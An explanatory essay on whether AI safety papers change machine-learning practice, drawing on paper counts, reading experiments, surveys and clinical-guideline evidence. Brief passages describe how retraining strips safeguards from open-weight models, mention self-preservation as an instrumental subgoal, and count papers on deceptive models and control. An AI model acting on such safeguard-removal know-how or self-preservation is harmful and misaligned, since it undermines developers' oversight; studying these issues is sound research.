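# Whether AI safety papers change how machine-learning researchers build systems

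## The steps between a published safety paper and a deployed system

AI safety research tries to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to measure how likely harm is. One part of it, alignment, tries to get systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Most of this research is published as papers. The people best placed to act on them are machine-learning researchers and engineers, who build systems that learn from data. Only a minority of them specialise in safety, and they can read a paper, agree with it and even cite it without changing how they build. Several steps lie between publication and a safer deployed system, meaning one that real users depend on, and a method can fail at any of them.

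### What counts as a safety paper

Broadly, a safety paper mainly aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm or to measure that likelihood. Researchers define the category differently, so their counts differ. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. They chose a narrow definition that covered only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. By that definition, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts for keywords that also covered hate speech, fairness and factual errors. They found more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the papers at the conferences they searched.

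Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, covered an even wider range of subjects. They kept a paper if it was mainly about AI, cited the need for safe algorithms as a motive and offered lessons beyond one narrow application. Of roughly 2,780 candidates, 383 met these criteria. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which Silva and Oduro would mostly classify as reliability. Safety research also overlaps with ethics research. When *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by their vocabulary, 609 used terms from both fields. A claim about "safety papers" therefore needs a definition of the term, and a result about one set of them may not hold for another.

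*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is a safety paper by almost any definition. It concerns open-weight language models. Language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can remove safeguards that the developer added late, so O'Brien and colleagues asked whether removing text related to biological weapons before training would work better, since a model cannot easily produce information it never learned.

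Their filter works in two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of suspect terms, which clears more than 90% of documents. A small classifier, trained on expert-labelled examples, then judges the rest. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, then attacked them by training them further on hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the existing safeguards the team compared. The team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the conversation or a search tool fetched. None of the defences the team tested withstood retraining combined with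 such supplied text.

### How papers appear and how products get built

A machine-learning paper often appears first as a preprint, a manuscript posted online before peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that this is frequently true of safety research, and that some communities hold much of their discussion in online forums that scholarly indexes don't cover. The authors then usually submit the paper to a conference, where other researchers review it. Conferences fill much of the role that journals have in other sciences. Five leading ones published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Nobody reads that many papers a year, so acceptance at a conference guarantees very little attention. Many authors also put their software in a public code repository, where others can copy it to run themselves. O'Brien and colleagues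 released both their code and their trained models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. One post-training technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards outputs that people prefer. Developers next combine the model with an interface, filters and other software to make a usable system. They release it, often with a system card describing its tests and safeguards, and continue to monitor and update it.

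How hard it is to try a safety method depends heavily on where in this sequence it acts. Engineers can add a filter on a model's outputs to a finished product. A new post-training technique needs an existing base model and a moderate amount of computation. The data filter in *Deep Ignorance* has to be in place before pre-training starts, so a developer who reads the paper after that must wait for the next model, even if the results are convincing.

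### The chain of steps

For a published method to lead to a safer product, someone who could use it must first be exposed to it through a paper, talk, course, review or colleague. That person must believe that the problem matters and decide to spend time on this particular method. Their attempt must produce a working implementation, and an organisation must release a product that contains it. Finally, the product must be measurably safer than it would have been without the method.

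Medical researchers have measured a similar process. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies of how doctors responded to 29 recommendations, using a model in which a doctor must be aware of a guideline, agree with it, adopt it and then adhere to it. The number of doctors fell at every step, and median adherence was 34%. With drug recommendations, the biggest drop came at the last step, when doctors who had adopted the advice did not keep to it. With recommendations on medical management, it came earlier, when doctors who knew the advice did not agree with it. Doctors' awareness of the drug recommendations was already high, so more publicity would do little to increase adherence to them. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps that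 extends to the patient's own adherence, and conclude that research does not spread into practice by itself.

AI safety papers are, if anything, less likely to change practice than clinical guidelines. A guideline turns evidence into advice for practitioners whose job is to treat patients, whereas a single safety paper addresses researchers who may have quite different goals. Its authors have also usually not tested the method on anyone else's system.

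The following numbers are invented, to show how losses compound. Each percentage applies only to the researchers who passed the step before.

| Step | Share who pass (invented) | Remaining from 10,000 researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| See the paper | 40% | 4,000 |
| Come to believe that the problem matters | 30% | 1,200 |
| Try the method | 30% | 360 |
| Get it working | 50% | 180 |
| Ship it in a product | 20% | 36 |

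The result is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36%. Although no single rate in the table is extremely low, only 36 of the 10,000 complete every step. If wider publicity brought the paper to all 10,000 and the other rates held, the figure would rise only to 0.9%.

Suppose the maintainers of a software library (ready-made code that other people build on) make the method its default setting. Users of the library no longer need to see the paper, care about the problem or decide to try the method. That removes the first three steps and leaves 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of researchers, about 28 times as many as before. This assumes that all 10,000 researchers use the library and that the last two rates stay the same. That is optimistic, because people who never chose a method may switch it off as soon as it is inconvenient. Someone also still has to persuade the few maintainers who now make the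 decision.

The arithmetic gives every researcher equal weight, but their real influence is very unequal. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which drew together more than 500 studies of how new ideas spread, the sociologist Everett Rogers distinguished choices individuals make for themselves from choices someone in authority makes for a whole group. One manager who controls the training of a widely used model can have more influence than thousands of researchers in the table.

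Rogers also named five attributes that speed adoption and help explain why some methods are adopted faster than others. Relative advantage is how much better the new thing is than what people already use. Compatibility is its fit with their existing tools, habits and values, and simplicity is how easily they can understand and use it. Trialability means they can test it on a small scale before committing. Observability means they can see the benefit in their own work or someone else's. In one famous early case, most Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn planted it on only part of their land in the first years, and the whole process took more than a decade.

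The filter in *Deep Ignorance* rates well on some parts of this scale and poorly on others. It beat the alternatives in the paper's own tests, fits into the data cleaning that developers already do, and relies mostly on simple text matching. But developers can see its full effect only by pre-training a model, and small trial models only partly solve that problem. The benefit is even harder to observe, because developers can't see the attacks that the filter prevents. Many safety methods share this last problem, whereas developers can see an improvement in speed or accuracy the first time they run the model.

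### Citations, attitudes, adoption and safer systems

Evidence about these steps comes in four forms: citations, stated attitudes, adoption, and the safety of the resulting systems. They measure different things, so a high figure for one is only weak evidence of a high figure for the next.

Citations are the easiest step to count. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors across academic fields how much particular references had influenced their research choices. Of the 17,154 references they rated, 54% had minor influence or less, which at most meant something like an added sentence in the discussion. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose from 6.2% if the cited paper had one citation to 15.6% if it had a thousand, so most citations of even well-known papers did not reflect a change in method. Citation counts can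 also understate influence, since an engineer who uses a library's default may never learn which paper it came from, let alone cite it.

Stated attitudes are people's survey answers about whether a problem matters or whether they would use a method, and they relate to the second and third steps. Such answers are a limited guide to behavior. In Mickan and colleagues' review, doctors who agreed with a guideline often did not follow it. Adoption means actual use in research or in a product, which observers can sometimes check directly in code or technical documentation. People can adopt a method without having a favorable view of it, or any view at all.

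Adopting a safety method does not necessarily make a new system safer than the one it replaces. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included. The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but the public can now download a model far more capable of hacking than the previous one, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

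Moonshot's decision looks like an application of the idea in *Deep Ignorance* to a different hazard, but the resemblance is poor evidence that the paper influenced it. Developers already filter training data to remove harmful content, duplicates and private information, so Moonshot's engineers could have come up with the measure without the paper. Crediting the paper would require evidence of a link, such as a citation in technical documentation, reused code or an engineer's account.

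Safety papers contain little evidence from deployed systems. In Silva and Oduro's count, 93.8% relied on automated metrics and 0.8% drew on deployed systems. Automated tests are useful for comparing methods, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. Independent checks also appear to be scarce. A pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found none in the ten alignment papers it examined. The sample was small and coded by one person, and the true share could be as high as 28% within the pilot's margin of error, but that would still leave most results unverified.

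### Why readers and non-readers are hard to compare

Comparing researchers who read safety papers with those who do not cannot by itself show whether the papers change practice, because the two groups differed before they read anything. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) gathers studies indicating that researchers choose their reading strategically and lean towards papers that are already highly cited. Someone who already worries about biological misuse is more likely to read *Deep Ignorance*, and would be more likely to filter training data even if the paper did not exist. If a survey finds more filtering among readers, some, possibly all, of the difference comes from that earlier worry, an effect statisticians call selection.

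A design decision can also lead to the reading, as when an engineer who has decided to build a filter looks for papers on filters. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that authors had discovered about 58% of their references before a project or early in it. They discovered the other 42% or so later, when many of the main choices had been made and the reading served to justify them.

Adjusting the comparison for seniority, field or employer removes some of the distortion, but people's prior concern about safety is hard to reconstruct afterwards. Asking them about it before they read helps more. The cleanest remedy is random assignment, which Teplitskiy and colleagues used for a smaller question in their survey. They showed some respondents how often a paper had been cited and hid the number from others. Seeing the number lowered respondents' opinion of papers in the less-cited half, and because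 the assignment was random, respondents' earlier tastes could not explain the difference.

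## Experiments on what reading changes

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether reading about AI risk changes experts' minds. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The randomised experiment was part of a survey of 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. About one in ten responded, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

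### A randomised reading experiment

Each participant received one of four short texts. In one, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author, summarised the main fears about alignment. Another, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid scenario of the near future. The third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned mainly about other technologies. The control text was a *WIRED* news article that described a trick for blocking malicious uses of AI and did not mention existential risk or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

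Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. The statements included "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Of the 111 participants, 87 continued past the reading. The 87 agreed slightly less with the first statement afterward and slightly more with the second, but neither change was statistically significant. Field also found no significant difference between the four texts. Participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant wrote of their text, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

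Even very different texts produced similar reactions. Field suggests this is because people hold robust worldviews about AI and may be defensive when someone challenges them. That is possible, but a small or badly matched experiment would give the same result. None of the four texts was a research paper. The control article described a safety technique, so under the broader definitions of safety research, every participant read about AI safety and the experiment compared kinds of safety writing. Field measured opinions within minutes of the reading, so the experiment could not show whether anyone later read more, changed a research project or tried a method.

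### What the experiment could have detected

The power of an experiment is its chance of finding an effect that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With 87 people in four groups, Field had about 22 per group. For a simple comparison of two groups of that size, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference that gives 80% power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/22 + 1/22) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations.

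The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. In Field's survey it ranged from 1.03 to 1.32 points across the nine statements. An effect of 0.85 standard deviations would therefore move the average reader roughly one point on the five-point scale, for example from "neutral" to "agree". A short text that moved three readers in ten by one point would have a respectable effect, but this comparison would usually miss it.

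Measuring people before and after reading can detect smaller effects than that. A sceptic and a worried researcher may be three points apart before either reads anything, and such differences add noise to comparisons between groups. Subtracting each person's first answer from their second removes these initial differences. If *r* is the correlation between the two answers, the standard deviation of the change is √(2(1 − *r*)) times that of a single answer. This factor is 0.63 for *r* = 0.8, a plausible value when people answer the same question twice in half an hour. For *r* = 0.5 it is 1, so subtracting doesn't reduce the noise.

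The table uses *r* = 0.8 and the average standard deviation across Field's statements, 1.18 points.

| Comparison | Smallest effect with 80% power | In points on the scale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two texts, answers after reading only | 0.85 SD | 1.0 |
| Two texts, change from before to after | 0.53 SD | 0.6 |
| Three warning texts combined against the control, change | 0.44 SD | 0.5 |
| All 87 participants before and after, no control | 0.19 SD | 0.2 |

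The last comparison is the most sensitive but the hardest to interpret. Without a control group, a shift might come from the text, from thinking about the questions for longer or from guessing what the researcher hoped to see. People may also repeat their first answer to appear consistent, which would hide a real change. Testing nine statements also makes it more likely that at least one result will look significant by chance. A standard correction for nine tests would raise the threshold in the first row to about 1.1 standard deviations.

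Agreement with the statement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks also had little room to rise. The average answer before reading was already 3.92 out of 5, and 77% agreed. To produce a detectable difference, a text would have had to bring its average reader almost to "strongly agree". Field's result makes a very large effect of one short text unlikely, but it is compatible with a modest effect or none.

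### Familiarity and concern

Field's survey is more informative about what experts already know. Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from the safety literature:

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---:|---:|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: systems with different goals tend to share subgoals such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
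| Coherent extrapolated volition: AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

The abstract understates experts' familiarity with instrumental convergence when it says that only 21% had "heard of" it. In the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% had heard of it, since 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it.

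Many participants were also unfamiliar with technical terms from their own field. About 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Plenty of people apply that principle daily without using its name. Someone may likewise have thought about how to supervise a very capable system without encountering the phrase "scalable oversight", so these figures are a better measure of exposure to the vocabulary than to the problems.

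People who knew the safety terms tended to be more concerned. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but this correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

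Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation doesn't establish this because of the selection problem described earlier, and the sample makes that problem worse. About 9% of participants were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship. Safety researchers need the vocabulary for their work and presumably chose that work because they were already concerned. Their average on the "overstated" statement was 1.57, against 3.27 for academics, so even this small group could account for much of the correlation. Sceptics may also read the arguments, reject them and see no reason to learn the specialised terms.

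An older and larger survey has the same limitation. In autumn 2019, about a year before NeurIPS first required authors to discuss their work's impact on society, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Only 3% said they were not at all familiar with AI safety, and 15% said they were very familiar, meaning they had worked on it. The survey defined AI safety broadly, to include making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. That helps explain why familiarity looks so much higher than in Field's survey, where people had to recognise particular theoretical terms.

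In the same survey, 68% wanted the field to give safety more priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the increase may come from wording, because the 2016 definition covered only research aimed mainly at reducing risk beyond what better-performing systems would achieve anyway. Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents more familiar with safety were more likely to support discussing a paper's ethical implications before publishing it, but again, familiarity was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the support. By 2019 most published researchers had heard of AI safety in this broad sense and said they wanted more of it, which makes ignorance of the field or open hostility to it a less likely explanation for low adoption.

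### What researchers like and what they do later

Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot in which 28 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences rated several introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how far they agreed with them and how informative they found them. They preferred technical material written by machine-learning researchers for their peers to long philosophical arguments about existential risk, including some that people in the safety community admire. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and objected to speculation.

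These ratings measure how much participants liked each text, which may have little to do with whether it changed their minds or their work. The favourite was a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that barely mentions alignment. Readers may have agreed with it because agreeing required them to accept so little. A less popular text might leave more of its readers aware that alignment is an active research field, or ready to notice a good paper on it later. The pilot did not ask participants whether they had changed their minds, and nobody tracked their later research.

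Gates's interviews come closer to measuring what people do. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) covers conversations from February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Of the 97 participants, 92 were recruited from submissions to two leading conferences. Gates presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussed them for 40 to 60 minutes, then emailed participants two yes-or-no questions five or six months later. When asked whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, 51% said yes, and 15% said it had caused them to take new actions in their work.

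Gates reports in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that 82 of the 86 people contacted replied, an unusually high rate that makes it unlikely that only enthusiasts answered. However, there was no control group, and people may have wanted to be polite to an interviewer they had met. A "new action" could be anything from reading one more article to starting a research project. Those answering yes would number only about a dozen, and Gates found that none of them had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Agreement with the arguments did not predict later effects either. People who said in the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting change of belief months later, but both measures are self-reports.

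The drop from 51% to 15% resembles the gap between agreement and action described earlier for clinical guidelines. Both figures come from people who had long one-on-one conversations, in which sceptics could raise objections and get answers. A paper does not allow that exchange, so the same people might well have reported smaller effects if they had only read the arguments.

Later outreach work has reported larger effects, but with weaker measurements. Arkose, a nonprofit that closed for lack of funding, held calls with 311 machine-learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Of the 52% of participants who gave feedback, 78% said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, which works out to about 41% of all participants. Respondents gave this feedback immediately after the call, when they could report only what they intended to do.

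As of late 2026, no published study appears to have followed ordinary machine-learning researchers' papers, code or jobs after they read safety research or took a safety course. Programmes that train people for safety careers are the most likely source of such evidence, since they hold records on thousands of applicants. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them. None had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomised trial, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims.

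MATS, a large mentorship programme, is one of the more open ones. In its alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated might have entered the field anyway, so what looks like the programme's effect may be its skill in selecting people. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied in the discussion that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers faster. He added that 78% of respondents in an earlier survey had said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though this is their own guess.

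A better and inexpensive test is possible because most programmes score applicants and accept those above a cut-off. People just above and just below it should be nearly alike, so if those just above are much more likely to work in safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity. Most cohorts are too small for it on their own (MATS has 60 scholars and another programme, ARENA, has 30), so Thomas-Walters proposes pooling several programmes. The result would still come from people who had applied to work on safety, so it would be little guide to the much larger group who build AI systems and have never considered such a programme.

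### Experiments with software developers and clinicians

Researchers have tested written guidance more thoroughly in other professions, the nearest of which is software development. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen half saw a short version of the code, with a link to the full text, and read that the code was the backbone of the company's culture. The control group read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

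Everyone then chose what to do in 11 scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas that developers had posted online. The code had no statistically significant effect on the answers to any scenario, among either students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues could check whether students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page, and excluding the two who had done neither did not change the results.

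In some scenarios, few participants chose the unethical option, so a code had little room to improve their decisions. One scenario was based on an engineer who took self-driving car software home from Waymo. Participants could copy company data to a personal drive or stay late at the office. One of the 63 students chose to copy the data. Among professionals, 5 of the 49 who saw the code and 6 of the 56 who didn't see it chose to copy the data. The control group was also reminded that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured the effect of the code beyond that reminder.

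The study was too small to reliably detect moderate effects. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, and a choice that divides people evenly, the difference between groups would have to be about 27 percentage points for the study to have 80% power. In the scenario on the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who saw the code picked the same option, against 59% of the control group. That gap would matter a good deal if it were real, but the study could not distinguish it from chance. The study also used scenarios to record what people said they would do, because participants in early interviews had been uncomfortable discussing their own ethical decisions.

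One scenario in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleaner when it detected an official test. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them was willing to write such software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). This comparison was not randomised, and students who follow the news may have been more cautious to begin with, so it does not prove that knowing the story mattered. But it suggests that it is worth comparing the effect of reading about a real failure with the effect of reading a list of principles.

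Medicine has by far the most evidence. The 2020 Cochrane review *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* gathered 84 studies of journal articles, guidelines and similar texts distributed to clinicians. Almost all compared clinicians who received the material with others who received nothing. In the randomised trials that measured yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a clinician prescribed a recommended drug, the median improvement was 4 percentage points (for example, from 50% to 54% of clinicians). The middle half of the results ranged from 1 to 9 points.

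Cochrane rates its confidence in this result as moderate. The median effect on patients' health was 2 points, which the reviewers describe as probably little or no difference. The equivalent in AI would be a developer adopting a safety method without making the product measurably safer. The reviewers also tried but failed to identify which features of a text made it more effective.

An earlier review, *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials* (Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues, 2015), was less favourable. It covered 40 studies of family doctors and others in primary care, and its pooled analysis of comparable results found no significant effect on doctors' knowledge, their behaviour or their patients. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because an effect of a few percentage points is easy to miss when studies differ in topic, design and quality. Only nine of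 the 40 studies measured whether doctors had received or read the material, so the results often reflect the effect of sending a text, which is bound to be smaller than the effect of reading it.

### Why Brazilian mayors acted on research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest positive result, from one of two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In it, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. Those who then saw the result of a real study moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards it on average, and gave larger studies more weight. About a quarter did not move at all, but on average the officials showed no tendency to favour findings that fitted their existing beliefs. This is some evidence against assuming, as Field suggests for AI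 experts, that people with established views will be defensive. However, one programme's measured effect is less likely to challenge a person's worldview than the claim that their own field endangers humanity.

The other experiment tested whether learning about research changed what governments did. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained the results of several randomised trials, showed a template letter and gave out a printed summary. Surveyors phoned municipal officials 15 to 24 months later to ask whether their municipality sent such reminders, without knowing which municipalities had been invited. In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised that probability by about 10 percentage points.

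Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, and they tended to be younger and better educated than the rest. To avoid this selection effect, the researchers compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for non-attendance. An effect of 10 points among those who attended implies about 3.8 points across everyone invited (0.379 × 10), close to the 4 points in the Cochrane review. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the margin of error on the 3.8 points at four or five points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

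The positive result and the null ones may therefore disagree less than they appear to. McNamara and colleagues would have missed an effect of 4 points, because their study could detect only differences of about 27 points or more in any one scenario. Field's experiment used a different scale, but it too could detect only large differences.

The mayors were also in a better position to act than participants in the other experiments. They already wanted more tax revenue, so nobody had to persuade them that the problem mattered. Reminder letters were cheap, politically harmless and easy to start sending, and the session gave mayors a template. As heads of their local governments, they could adopt the policy without persuading an employer. Hjort and colleagues chose the policy partly because it was cheap and simple, and acknowledge that this made a change more likely. Participants in Field's experiment,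 by contrast, read a broad warning about the future that included no specific action to take.

The live session may have mattered too. *'It depends'*, a 2024 overview of 86 systematic reviews on getting research into clinical practice, describes one review in which teaching that included face-to-face contact improved emergency nurses' knowledge, skills and behaviour. The evidence is modest, because many of the underlying studies were small and relied on nurses' assessments of themselves. In the Brazilian experiment, everyone who attended received the talk, the template and the printed summary together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The effect may not have depended on the research findings. Some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and a plain recommendation from a trusted organisation might have been just as effective. The session did not lead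 municipalities to adopt another common tax measure, financial incentives for paying on time, so a general increase in attention to taxes is a less likely explanation.

Few safety papers have such favourable conditions. In Gates's interviews, researchers who were open to alignment work mostly said they would need to learn more about it or have a more specific question to work on. Others said it was not their problem, or that they would need to see examples in current systems. A paper that gives engineers working code for a fault they already want to fix is much more like the tax letters than a paper arguing that a whole class of systems may become dangerous. Engineers usually also need computing time and a manager's approval, which the mayors did not need.

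Nobody has tested whether reading an AI safety paper changes what machine-learning engineers do, and a proper trial would have to be large. If 5% of engineers would adopt a safety method anyway, and sending them a paper with working code raised this to 9%, the gain would be 4 points, as in the Cochrane review. A trial would need about 630 engineers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Its total would be more than ten times the number of people who completed Field's experiment. If a third of engineers already used the method, as with the Brazilian reminder letters, detecting the same gain would require about 2,200 in each group.

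## Conferences as a channel: who meets safety work and what the rules require

A trial of that kind would send a safety paper to every participant. Outside a trial, researchers have to come across one themselves, and the leading conferences are a likely place. Conferences can also require every author to address questions about harm before submitting a paper. NeurIPS began doing this in 2020, and several studies have examined how authors responded.

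### How many safety papers the conferences publish

The two counts of safety papers introduced earlier differ in size, and they differ even more in how much growth they show. Silva and Oduro found the following at ten conferences:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
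| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The figure for 2021 and 2022 is the six-year total, 2,182, minus the other years. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share of papers rose about thirteenfold over the period, mostly after 2023. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that it rose by only a third, from 9% in 2022 (about 600 papers) to 12% in 2025. They found nearly five times as many safety papers in 2022 alone as Silva and Oduro found in 2021 and 2022 combined, but only about 1.6 times as many in 2025.

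Most of the difference comes from method. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for general terms, such as "safe", "harm", "threat" and "risk", and terms for particular harms, such as "toxic", "fairness" and "misinformation". Some of these words have unrelated technical meanings. "Risk", for example, can mean a model's average error. They made some terms more specific to avoid false matches, but there were too many papers to check by hand, and they say they cared more about the trend than the exact numbers.

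Silva and Oduro instead had a language model read each title and abstract and classify the paper as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. This deliberately lenient first pass produced 3,172 safety papers. A second pass, with more detailed instructions, kept the 2,182 in which safety was the main goal or as important as any other. The second pass was the least certain step. When a different language model repeated it on a sample, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance because most papers passed.

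Under these rules, a paper on social bias in a language model usually counts as ethics, and one on protecting an image classifier from manipulated pictures counts as reliability. Chalkidis and Søgaard's search could pick up both. Adding Silva and Oduro's ethics papers to their safety papers for 2025, without the three specialist ethics conferences, gives 2,091, or 10.6% of papers, which is close to the larger count. The match is partly coincidence, since the conferences differ slightly and the ethics class includes privacy, which was not among Chalkidis and Søgaard's search terms. But the overlap with ethics also helps explain the different growth rates. Ethics papers made up a fairly steady 5% to 7% of the total throughout, so including them raises the early figures and makes the growth look slower.

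What counts as safety research is also much less settled than what counts as ethics research. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from *Mind the Gap!* for 4,317 papers in both datasets. They had classed 81% of the other study's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of its safety papers as safety. They had classed nearly a third of that study's safety papers as general machine learning, in some cases because the papers used words such as "conservative" in a purely technical sense.

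Even the narrow count implies that researchers are now much more likely to come across safety work. Someone who looked at 20 randomly chosen conference papers in a year had about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of seeing at least one safety paper in 2020, and about a 73% chance (1 − 0.936²⁰) in 2025. Real readers choose papers close to their own work, so someone who designs faster training algorithms may still see none. But about 97% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count were at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where such people publish, and only 63 were at the three ethics conferences. The count covers only main conference tracks, not workshops, journals, preprints or company reports.

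### What the papers are about

Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422, and alignment training has 398. Few papers address the risks that feature most in public arguments about AI catastrophe. Only 28 in six years dealt mainly with biological weapons, tests for dangerous capabilities, models that deceive their developers, or ways to control a model that might be working against them.

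The mix of safety topics has changed as the number of papers has grown. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while attacks, defences, alignment training and evaluation together rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, fell from 18% to under 1%. The 2020 percentages are unstable because there were only 34 papers that year. They still imply that the number of papers grew even in the areas whose shares fell, from about 19 in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025 for interpretability, and from about six to about eight for agent foundations.

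Silva and Oduro connect this change to the spread of chat models. The change probably makes safety research easier for other researchers to adopt, because people who already train language models can try a new training method or attack on their own systems. They may not need to share the worries behind a paper, since 37% of the safety abstracts did not describe any harm. This could help a method spread without making its users more concerned about safety.

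About 17 safety papers in six years (0.8%) drew on deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Only 1.1% of safety papers included a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers.

### Who works with whom

Researchers also come across ideas through the people they work with. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped these connections among safety and ethics researchers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model remove irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each author by the balance of safety and ethics terms in their papers and linked co-authors. To keep the network from being too sparse to analyse, they dropped everyone with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 people.

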